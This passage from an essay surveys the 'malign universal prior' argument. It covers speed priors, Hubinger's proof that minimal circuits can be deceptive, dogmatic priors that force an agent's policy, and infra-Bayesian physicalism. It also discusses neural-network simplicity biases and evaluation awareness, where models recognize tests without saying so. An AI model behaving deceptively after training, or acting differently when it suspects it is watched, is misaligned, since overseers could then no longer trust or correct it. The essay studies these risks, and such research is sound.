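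A commenter on a related argument by Christiano pointed out that a user who already knows what matters can act as if unsimulated, because the unsimulated copies have far more influence. This is close to Matolcsi's remedy. An AI that has to learn its goals by watching people, however, is in a weaker position, because simulators could persuade it that the people it sees are imitations whose real wishes match the simulators' own. Someone replied that an AI that ignored all simulation hypotheses would still learn the right goals in the real world, but then conceded that its designers would need a formal definition of the hypotheses to ignore.

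## Changes to the prior meant to lower that weight

Someone who can't tell when simulators have influenced a forecast can't reject that influence, but could start from a prior that gives simulators less weight. The universal prior ignores how long a program runs. It measures the program's length on a machine that simulators can identify, and it makes each hypothesis specify where in its world the inputs come from. All three features help simulators, and researchers have looked at changing each of them.

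### Charging for running time

The simulators' program is short, but it has to run until life evolves, masters its physics and simulates other worlds. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity counts those steps by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ t(p, x)), over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

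Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, build a prior directly on this measure:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x), over all programs p that print x.

If the simulators' program needs 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many steps as the plain one, the time penalty reduces its weight by the same factor, as if it were 100 bits longer. In the earlier example of simulators who copy only decision-makers, their program had 1,340 bits and the plain program had 1,400. With the time penalty, the simulators' program goes from 60 bits shorter than the plain one to, in effect, 40 bits longer.

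Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Programs that print the data in an early phase receive more weight. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this amounts to

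S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2 × length of p) / t(p, x).

Length counts twice here, so running time matters relatively less. The simulators' 60-bit lead doubles to 120 bits, which leaves them 20 bits ahead after the 100-bit penalty for their slowness. The two speed priors can therefore make different hypotheses more probable, even given the same lengths and running times.

Under the universal prior, data that two hypotheses predict equally well leave their odds unchanged. A speed prior can still change the odds, because it penalizes running time, which grows as the programs print more data. Filan and colleagues prove that if some program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, then the share of the weight from programs whose running times grow faster than f(n) approaches zero. If the simulators' program were slower than the plain one by a factor of n, its penalty would be 20 bits after a million bits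 of data and 40 after a trillion. Canceling a 60-bit lead would take 2⁶⁰ bits of data, or about 36,500 years of recording by a camera that produces a million bits per second. If the program were slower by a constant factor, the penalty would not grow.

The error bounds for speed priors are weaker than those for the universal prior. They apply to data from sources that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. If the source involves no chance, the number of errors may keep growing with the number of observations, n, but no faster than the logarithm of n. Under the first speed prior, the total logarithmic loss is at most the length of the true program plus the logarithm of its running time. For a 500-bit program that takes n² steps, that is about 580 bits after a trillion observations, which would allow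 29 surprises of 20 bits each, compared with 25 under the universal prior. For sources that involve chance, Filan and colleagues prove a bound for their own prior but suspect that Schmidhuber's has no similar one.

Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired relative accuracy. Computing Schmidhuber's takes at most exponential time in the length of the data, and computing the other takes at most doubly exponential time. Neither is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a polynomial-time program could use it to produce a sequence in which every bit is the one with the lower probability under that prior. The prior's predictions would then have to become accurate on this sequence while being wrong at every bit, which is impossible. Simulators whose world is computable in polynomial time therefore can't calculate either prior in general, which is a milder form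 of the difficulty that nostalgebraist raised about the universal prior.

### When the apparent laws are slow too

A penalty on running time also lowers the weight of the plain hypothesis, as one critic in the discussion of Wyeth's post pointed out. The hypothesis has a short program because it computes a whole universe from simple laws, including galaxies that the camera never records.

Suppose, with invented figures, that computing our universe up to the present takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, while a rough model of the street in front of the camera takes 2⁶⁰. The first speed prior penalizes the plain hypothesis by 400 bits for time and the rough model by 60, so the rough model can be 340 bits longer than the plain program and still have the same weight. A prior that favored such models would avoid simulators but would also lose much of what makes physics useful, such as correct forecasts in situations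 the camera has never recorded.

Simulators might be faster than the plain program. They don't have to compute our universe atom by atom if a coarser calculation produces the same camera signal, and a civilization can look for shortcuts that a short program lacks. If their whole world, including that calculation, took 2³⁵⁰ steps, the time penalty would favor them by 50 bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that a speed prior may reduce the simulators' weight, because taking over a world and studying its physics takes a long time, but that a world with very fast agents might still dominate.

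In the review of that essay, Kosoy expects the problem to affect speed priors too. The speed prior penalizes a program for every step it runs, but a program can avoid most of the penalty for simulating billions of years of evolution by only reasoning about simulators.

### Fast programs that search for slower ones

A penalty on time might also discourage deception directly. A program that behaves well during training and differently afterwards has to check which situation it is in, and an honest program can skip the check. Christiano had asked whether the fastest way to solve a problem is therefore always free of deception. Evan Hubinger studied this question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) using circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple logic gates. The minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that performs well enough.

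Hubinger's result rests on two assumptions:

- There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a required average performance first searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.

There is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively. The proof combines all the tasks in the set into one, in which one of the original tasks is chosen at random at the start and kept throughout. A circuit performs well on the combined task exactly when it performs well on average across the set, so the same circuit is minimal for both. When the problematic task is chosen, this circuit finds and runs the deceptive policy.

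With enough tasks, the smallest circuit would search for the right policy for each task instead of storing them all. Hubinger's example is a circuit that must learn to classify images from a new set of training examples each time. A table of stored answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning procedure takes a constant amount of time per problem, so the table eventually needs a larger circuit.

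The fastest search also may not find the fastest policy. Suppose one search takes 1,000 steps to find a policy that runs in 10, and another takes 100 steps to find a policy that runs in 200. The second is faster overall, at 300 steps compared with 1,010, but its policy has twenty times as many steps to reason, including about whether to deceive. If the fast search is also biased toward simple policies, the program has the dangers of a simplicity prior even though the designer selected it for speed.

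One commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, or any property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other kind of behavior. The converse is trivially true, because a single task with a deceptive minimal circuit is already a set of tasks of the required kind. On this reading, Hubinger showed that two open questions are equivalent without answering either. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than the post suggested, and said the story about searching was there to make the assumptions plausible.

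Another commenter doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write a direct program for it, the commenter argued, but such a program would be faster. Selecting for the greatest speed should therefore remove the search and keep only its result. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are too many such functions to store the answers, and Hubinger would be surprised if the fastest method were very different from gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would fail here but still expected a combination of specialized rules to be faster than a general search.

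Hubinger concludes that penalizing time can't be the whole solution, though it might be part of one. The counterexample might fail if something forced the circuit to search only among minimal circuits, but how to force this is an open problem. The result concerns deceptive behavior of any origin, so it doesn't establish how much weight a speed prior gives to simulators in other worlds.

### Choosing the machine

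Changing the universal machine can reverse which of two hypotheses is shorter. Suppose that on machine U the plain program has 1,400 bits and a simulators' program has 1,500. A second machine, V, reads one extra bit at the start of every program. If that bit is 0, V runs the rest as a program for U; if it is 1, V runs a built-in copy of the simulators' program. V can still compute everything that U can, so it is universal. On V the plain program has 1,401 bits and the simulators' program has 1 bit. A hypothesis's length on U and its length on V still differ by at most a constant, but that constant is about 1,500 bits because an interpreter for V on U has to include the built-in program.

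Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a simpler case. After ten zeros in a row, most people expect another zero. On a "natural" machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. The name comes from "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is in ours. A hypothesis that includes a simulators' switch has the same form as Neth's second program, so on some machines it is simpler than the same hypothesis without the switch.

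A designer could use this freedom to try to help the plain hypothesis, for instance by choosing a machine with a 10-bit shorthand for our world's laws and starting conditions. In the example of simulators who copy only decision-makers, the shorthand would shrink the plain program from 1,400 bits to 310, and the simulators' program, which could use it too, from 1,340 bits to 450. The plain hypothesis would go from 60 bits behind to 140 bits ahead, because simulators would no longer gain anything by ignoring lifeless worlds. But the designer would need to know the laws and starting conditions in advance, whereas someone using the universal prior is supposed to learn them from data.

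A bad choice of machine does the most damage when an agent uses the prior to choose actions. For prediction alone, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has no comparable guarantee. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make the agent follow almost any computable policy, such as doing nothing.

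The construction adds one hypothesis to an ordinary universal prior. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts until the agent departs from the chosen policy, after which all rewards are zero forever. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and the added hypothesis has 100 times the weight of the ordinary prior, or about 99 percent of the total. Even if disobeying would earn a reward of 1 under the ordinary prior, its expected reward is below 0.01, so the agent obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. While it obeys, the added hypothesis and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so no observation changes their odds. Similarly, a user who always gives in to simulators' threats gets no evidence about whether they would be carried out.

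Rathmanner and Hutter hoped to exclude such machines by requiring a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter calculate how long the interpreters would be. With the figures above, the machine that produces the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter has to include a description of the reference machine, the chosen policy and the threshold of 0.01. If the policy is as simple as doing nothing, a limit on interpreter length in both directions might still admit this machine.

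The limit would work better against another of their constructions, a machine that makes an agent with a lifetime of m steps indifferent between all its actions. This machine needs m extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, or a million extra bits for a lifetime of a million steps.

Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010 by giving each machine a probability that depends on how short a program other machines need to imitate it. The method requires a set of probabilities that reapplying the rule would not change, and Müller found that no such set exists. An agent can also reduce its dependence on the choice of machine by exploring more, but it would have to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

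### Approximations that may never agree

Defenders of the universal prior answer that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, because two users with different machines will almost certainly come to agree about all future observations as they see more of the same data. Neth accepts this but notes that it gives no reason to prefer green to grue after any finite number of emeralds.

The long-run agreement holds for the exact prior, which nobody can compute. Neth argues that this agreement can disappear when people use workable approximations instead. Putnam argued that every computable prior assigns zero probability to some computable sequence, such as the one in which each term is the opposite of what the prior forecasts.

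Suppose a prior treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. After any number of zeros, it still assigns probability zero to the zeros continuing forever and one half to the next bit being 1. A second prior divides its weight equally between the fair coin and the hypothesis that all bits are zero. After 20 zeros, its odds in favor of endless zeros are about a million to one, and if the zeros continue, the probability it assigns to them never ending approaches one.

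This kind of conflict can arise whenever two priors give zero probability to different events. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give some probability to the two priors moving toward complete disagreement as both are updated on the same data. Two approximations can differ in this way because they start from different machines or use different methods to approximate the same one. One might run programs for long enough that simulators appear in some of them, while another might stop before life evolves. The first could give simulators most of the weight and the second none, and data from before a switch would not bring the two any closer.

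The exact prior guarantees agreement but is unusable, and the approximations that are usable may not guarantee it. Designers could restore agreement by requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences. They would then be assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

One objection to Neth is that the exact prior could still represent the user's real beliefs, and that the user needs approximations only to calculate and report them. Neth doubts that any physical person or machine can hold beliefs it could not compute.

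### Drawing the machine from history

Xu proposes hiding the choice of machine from simulators, for example by making it depend on very precise historical data. Simulators would have to reproduce that history exactly to learn which machine a user had drawn. If they couldn't do this, no civilization would get the part of the anthropic update that comes from the choice of machine, and perhaps none would find the decision worth influencing.

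Suppose a user draws one of 2²⁰ machines (about a million) at random, and each machine favors a different civilization. The machine drawn gives some civilization an unusually high weight, but that civilization did not know which machine would be drawn when it decided whether to copy the user's data. It had about one chance in a million of gaining anything, so it would not try if the attempt took resources worth more than a millionth of the value of control.

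Xu names two assumptions behind this proposal. The first is that precise histories are difficult to simulate, which may not be true in every world. The second is that the civilizations cannot coordinate. If they could make an acausal agreement, each could act for the whole group when influencing the users who draw its machine, and every member would share in the gains whichever machine was drawn.

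The proposal also removes only the 20 to 30 bits of the simulators' advantage that Xu attributes to the choice of machine. The simulators keep the savings from choosing important decisions and ignoring stars and dust clouds.

### Hypotheses about the world instead of the input stream

According to Kosoy, a Cartesian inductor favors simulators because they shorten its bridge rule. The direct remedy is a theory of prediction whose hypotheses need no bridge rule. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose one in which the agent looks for itself among the computations that a world performs.

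Infra-Bayesianism first replaces single probabilities with sets of them. An ordinary Bayesian betting on whether a ball drawn from an urn is red needs one probability. An infra-Bayesian who knows only that between 30 and 70 of the 100 balls are red can keep every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 without ranking them. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, which has no definite probabilities, Knightian. The agent judges each choice by the worst expected result that the set allows. For a bet that costs $4 and pays $10 if the ball is red, the worst expected payment is $3, so the agent declines. Someone who settled on a probability of one half would expect $5 and accept.

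Sets are useful to an agent that is too small to contain an exact model of its world. A hypothesis can specify one regularity and leave everything else open, so the agent can learn that regularity even if none of its hypotheses is a complete and correct description of the world.

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over combinations of what various computations output and what physical state the world is in. Hypotheses may describe physical states in entirely different terms, so one could refer to particles and another to the cells of a grid.

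The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that determines, roughly, which computations the world carries out under each hypothesis. As a simplified example, suppose a program prints either 0 or 1, and the agent has not worked out which. In one possible world, a screen displays the program's result, so the screen would be different if the result were different. The transform counts the program as running in that world. In another possible world, the screen shows 0 whatever the program's result is. The state of that world is compatible with both results, so the transform does not count the program as running there.

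This test works only if the agent treats the result as open. If the hypothesis were a single distribution in which the result was certain to be 1, every physical state would occur only together with a 1, even in a world with no screen, and the program would count as running everywhere. Every world would likewise count as computing 2 + 2. An ordinary Bayesian version of the theory fails for this reason. The agent also has to keep its own future choices open to compare them.

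Finally, the agent applies the transform to its own program. Wherever a world runs that program, the agent counts itself as present, with whatever inputs the program receives there. The hypothesis therefore needs no bits to specify where the agent's sensor is or how to read it. The agent chooses a policy by comparing how well each would do across its hypotheses, using a utility function that depends on which computations run and what they produce. According to Kosoy, the agent has a formula for evaluating policies but no expectations about its next observation as such.

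### What removing the bridge rules leaves

Kosoy claims that this theory reduces the problem without eliminating it. Simulation hypotheses remain under consideration but lose their "astronomical advantage" in simplicity. Without bridge rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and Kosoy asks what a simulation hypothesis explains about those laws that the true hypothesis does not.

In the example of simulators who copy only decision-makers, they saved 260 bits on the sensor and 200 bits by skipping lifeless worlds. If the new theory removes the saving on the sensor and also the 150 bits needed to locate their stored streams, they still save 200 bits, but the outer world adds 250. They would then trail by 50 bits instead of leading by 60. If skipping lifeless worlds had saved them 300 bits, they would still lead by 50.

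A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* doubted that removing the bridge rules was enough. Kosoy had suggested combining the theory with confidence thresholds, as in predictors that ask for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. The commenter said such methods fail once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 percent of the probability, so the true hypothesis must come within about 30 bits of them. The commenter thought that simulators' interest in important decisions would still give them a large advantage, and that only a change in how the agent makes decisions could remove it.

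The commenter proposed that the agent evaluate actions by their consequences for things it values and use induction only as a tool. Simulators might then dominate the forecast of the agent's experiences but not its estimate of what matters. Like Matolcsi's remedy, this would not protect an agent that has to learn its values by observing people. Kosoy replied that the new theory already works roughly this way, since it evaluates policies, not experiences.

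Kosoy also suspects that two agents who live in the same world and use this theory must converge to the same beliefs. If so, the summoned being and the milkmaid would come to agree, and an AI could not come to believe in simulators whom its user had good reason to dismiss. Kosoy had neither a proof nor an exact statement of the theorem. Kosoy and Appel give proofs for the mathematics of their framework, but their argument that it weakens simulators is informal.

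Kosoy considers the strongest objection to be the theory's monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never prefer that the world run fewer computations. The agent can't regard any computation as worse than nothing, even one that amounts to a life of suffering, which most people would rather prevent. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported no new problems with it but little progress on the open ones. Every solution to this conflict that Kosoy knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

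Another commenter doubted that programmers would ever be able to apply such a theory. People seem to develop anything like a bridge rule through learning and experience, and the same might be true of an AI whose designers never write its hypotheses down. The commenter preferred to train the AI to dislike rethinking its whole picture of reality in response to arguments about which observer it is, and to stop and ask its supervisors when it was tempted to. Kosoy thought something like this might be possible but not easy, and added that programmers do control the hypotheses, because their code works well for some and badly for others.

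## Whether trained neural networks carry a prior of this kind

Training a neural network adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs fit the data. Nobody writes down the network's hypotheses, so any prior it has comes from its architecture, its training procedure and the data. In 2020 Christiano argued that this implicit prior is the wrong one and creates a problem like the universal prior's.

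Christiano notes that a universal prior can contain a belief in two ways. A program may express the belief directly, or it may describe another prior that includes it. As with the simulators, an agent that uses a better prior can come to dominate the predictions if describing the agent takes few enough bits. He expects the same of neural networks because he thinks the simplest good predictors they could learn would be programs that pursue accurate prediction as a goal.

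Such a program might generalize badly to questions that training did not cover. It might also predict well only to serve some unrelated aim, and stop predicting well once nobody could check its answers. Christiano finds it unclear how serious these problems are in practice. He would prefer to solve them by giving the network a prior so good that no program inside it can do better. Kosoy's claim is broader, since it covers any sufficiently powerful Cartesian inductor.

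The claim about simulators requires a network to give substantial probability to agents elsewhere choosing its inputs, and to do so because a short program describes those agents. A network could have the wrong prior without giving simulators any weight, for example by learning to recognize cows by the grass around them. Even a network that contained a deceptive agent would not confirm the claim, because training in our own world would have produced that agent.

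### How often a random network computes a simple function

A network's weights determine which function it computes, so choosing the weights at random produces a probability distribution over functions. Researchers can treat this distribution as the network's prior.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this distribution for functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is a table of 128 output bits, one for each possible input, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. They drew 100 million random sets of weights for a ten-layer network and recorded which function each one computed. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its table's estimated complexity. The number of tables with complexity K grows as about 2^K, which nearly cancels this fall, so a random network is about as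 likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a table picked by coin tosses would almost always be complex.

They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. The trained networks did far better when the target function was simple. Networks that started from more widely spread weights had a weaker preference for simple functions and made many more errors on simple targets. Both kinds did poorly on very complex targets. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), concludes that the preference exactly offsets the growth in the number of complex functions.

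The formula looks like the universal prior's, but Mingard and colleagues use a Lempel-Ziv measure for K instead of program length. This measure is low when the table repeats patterns. A long stretch of the binary digits of pi would score about as high as coin tosses, although a short program prints it. A program that contains simulators is likewise short, but its output follows from a long and complicated history. The same is true of the plain hypothesis about a camera, so a preference for low Lempel-Ziv complexity gives little reason to expect either one. The functions are also much smaller than the programs in the earlier example of simulators who copy only decision-makers. Each function takes at most 128 bits to write out, whereas those programs had 1,340 and 1,400.

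*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses another sense of "simple": a function is simple if it has low entropy, meaning that it gives the same answer to almost every input. The rule "repeat the first input bit" can be written as a very short program, but it returns 0 and 1 equally often, so it has the highest possible entropy. For images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, Mingard and colleagues use a third measure, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between a network's categories are packed. They leave open whether the links to Solomonoff induction are "superficial or profound".

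*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) questions this type of explanation because a preference for simple functions explains good predictions only if the simpler functions are also the better ones, which is a further assumption. Sterkenburg likewise argues that no theory of universal induction justifies a network's preferences, and that researchers should work out what those preferences assume about the data. If a network's preferences suit handwritten digits, that is no evidence of which hypotheses it would favor about where its inputs come from.

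### Random weights and trained weights

Training may add preferences that random weights lack. However, Mingard and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that gradient descent reaches each function about as often as that function appears among randomly weighted networks that fit the data.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this agreement on image recognition in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Almost no random network fits even a few hundred images, so they used a method from statistical physics that takes a random walk through the possible weights and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The table gives the results for their smallest network on new images of handwritten digits.

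| Training images | Typical random network that fits them all | Network trained by stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The gap generally shrank with more data, though not in every comparison. So with little data, much of a network's ability to generalize comes from the training procedure, which the distribution from random weights leaves out. Pakman and colleagues stress that their networks differ from typical modern ones, so the experiment does not show how the two compare in a language model.

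### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks a universal prior directly. They ran random programs in a language with seven instructions and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. A network with the lowest possible average logarithmic loss would make the same forecasts as the prior that the programs came from. In this experiment, a simple sequence is one that random programs are likely to print, which is close to what simplicity means under the universal prior.

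Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. The networks never saw the programs that generated the sequences, but they all beat a benchmark that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from those programs. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, also became slightly more accurate on 15 other algorithmic tasks. But in parallel experiments on other kinds of data, Transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that any of their networks imitates the universality of Solomonoff induction.

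Each program was limited to 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells, far too few to compute a world in which life evolves. None of the training data came from simulators, so a network that learned this prior perfectly would give them no weight.

Removing those limits would probably make no difference. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million in total (about 2²⁶). Xu guessed that a program with simulators would take 16 bytes, or 128 bits. If random sampling produces that program with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance that it appears at least once in training is about 2⁻¹⁰². *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* states that the ideal version of this kind of training is as uncomputable as Solomonoff induction itself.

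A network might still come so close to the universal prior that it inherited the prior's weight on simulators without ever seeing them. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how little closeness on average guarantees in rare cases. Suppose that a predictor's average logarithmic loss is within η bits of the ideal predictor's, where the average runs over all sources in proportion to their prior weight. For a source with weight w, the predictor's total expected squared error is then at most about

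1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

Under the universal prior, w is about 2^(−K), so each additional bit of description doubles the second term. If η is 0.001, the bound for a source with weight 2⁻²⁰ is about 1,170, compared with 22 if η were zero, and for a source with weight 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ it exceeds 10¹⁴⁷.

Li and Teng also prove that some sources produce errors of this size. They take an opening to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability and replace the forecasts after it with 50/50 forecasts. If the opening has probability 2⁻²⁰, replacing the next 1,000 forecasts raises the average loss by less than 0.001 bits. But for a deterministic source with this opening, the replacement forecasts have a total squared error of 500. When Li and Teng average over sources, weighted by the prior, the extra error is only of the order of η.

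An important decision after a long and particular history is a rare case, so a network could match the universal prior almost perfectly on average and still make any forecast there. Approximating the universal prior is therefore not enough to show that arguments for the prior being malign apply to a network, or that the stronger error bounds for the exact prior do.

### A language model that reasons about a manipulated predictor

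Cleo Nardo argued in 2022 that a language model might take simulators seriously without simulating their world, as Kosoy's summoned being did. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists Nardo's essay among the variations on Christiano's argument.

In Nardo's story, Alice finds a box with a red button and thinks it makes ice cream. In fact it would release gremlins into her world. If she consulted the universal prior, some of its programs would contain gremlins who want her to press the button. They would give their own copy of Alice a real ice-cream maker, which would slightly raise the probability that the box is harmless. Alice asks a language model instead, and the model could interpret her question in several ways:

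- In how many possible worlds does such a box make ice cream?
- In how many possible worlds would a machine that simulated the world conclude that it does?
- If a machine simulated every possible world and counted the ones with an ice-cream maker, what would its count be?

Under the first interpretation, the model can correctly warn Alice. Under the others, it estimates what an imaginary machine would report. If the model predicts that gremlins could influence such a machine, an accurate estimate includes their influence. In the worst case, it predicts that they would escape from their simulation and make the machine report 99 percent. The model doesn't have to simulate any gremlins to predict this, since it could learn how they would behave by reading Christiano's argument.

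Nardo worries that a simulator and a simulator of a simulator would both be valid generalizations from the training data. But no such machine exists, so the data cannot contain its reports, and Nardo gives no reason why training would lead to the more roundabout interpretation. Nardo also admits that human reasoning roughly approximates the universal prior, yet people don't seem to have this problem.

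A similar scenario from an online discussion does not involve other worlds. Someone asks a language model to continue a text that a website will supposedly publish in 2050. The model may assign a high probability to a future in which hostile AI systems are in control and produce large numbers of harmful continuations of every prompt that people might once have used. It would then also assign a high probability to a harmful continuation. The danger depends on the model's predictions about future authors and the number of copies they make, not on program length.

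A commenter on nostalgebraist's post thought that Christiano's argument did not apply to real systems, because it assumes an agent that uses a "big dumb hard-coded module" to work out where it is among all possible worlds and then acts blindly on the answer. The commenter thought that a very capable system developed from a language model would be unlikely to reason about its location so naively, and expected it to dismiss worlds full of manipulators, as people can.

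The defender of the argument replied that it is an extreme case of a common problem, in which a badly specified prior causes unexpected behavior. For example, a program that plans by searching through possible moves may have learned to overrate having money. It will then consider only strategies that bring in money, and will seem to value money for its own sake even though its stated goal doesn't mention money. The example supports the claim that networks can have the wrong prior, but it involves no simulators. The defender also accepted that if a predictor made the best possible use of its computing power, agents inside its hypotheses could not take over, because they could not predict better than the alternatives. The defender thought real algorithms usually fall short of that.

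### Models that suspect a test

Language models sometimes conclude that someone has staged their inputs. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first anecdotal report to 2024, when Claude 3 Opus speculated during a task that someone had inserted a sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention."

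Some studies measure whether models can recognize a test when asked. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score among nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents. *EvalDetectBench* found that results depend on how researchers word the question and on which model wrote the transcripts.

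A model that can recognize tests might not think about them unless someone asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of test recognition in the internal activity of six openly available models. In every model, a linear calculation on that activity could distinguish tests from other inputs, with best scores above 0.7.

Anthropic's reports on its own models contain few comparable figures. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic describes "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on behavior. In the Claude Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness significant and says the model does not always verbalize it. Anthropic reports significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than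 in earlier models.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity suggested awareness of a possible test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. Its written comments about being tested were about 30 percent more frequent than those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributed mostly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them.

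None of these figures measures a simplicity prior. The models suspect people in our own world of writing test prompts, and they are often right. They can learn about such tests from their training data, and the prompts contain clues. According to the same summary, the clear cases with Mythos Preview came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it, or from prompts meant to suggest a test.

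Suppose one conversation in ten is a test, and some odd detail is nine times as common in tests as in real use. Noticing the detail raises the probability of a test from 10 to 50 percent. This calculation doesn't use program length. The universal prior's weight on simulators matters instead when staged and ordinary inputs have been identical so far.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also compared successive versions of the Olmo model. The awareness was already present after the initial training on text. It grew during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example responses, and then stayed about the same. One would expect this pattern if models learn the awareness from data, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from the architecture.

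To measure a simplicity prior, an experimenter could give a network data that fit an ordinary source and a staged source equally well, with the staged source later switching to something else. The experimenter would keep the frequency of staged sources in training fixed and vary only the length of the shortest program that generates them. If the network gave the switch a higher probability when that program was shorter, neither clues in the data nor training frequency could explain the difference. The experiments on Boolean functions and random programs did not make this comparison between staged and ordinary sources, and the studies of evaluation awareness did not vary program length.
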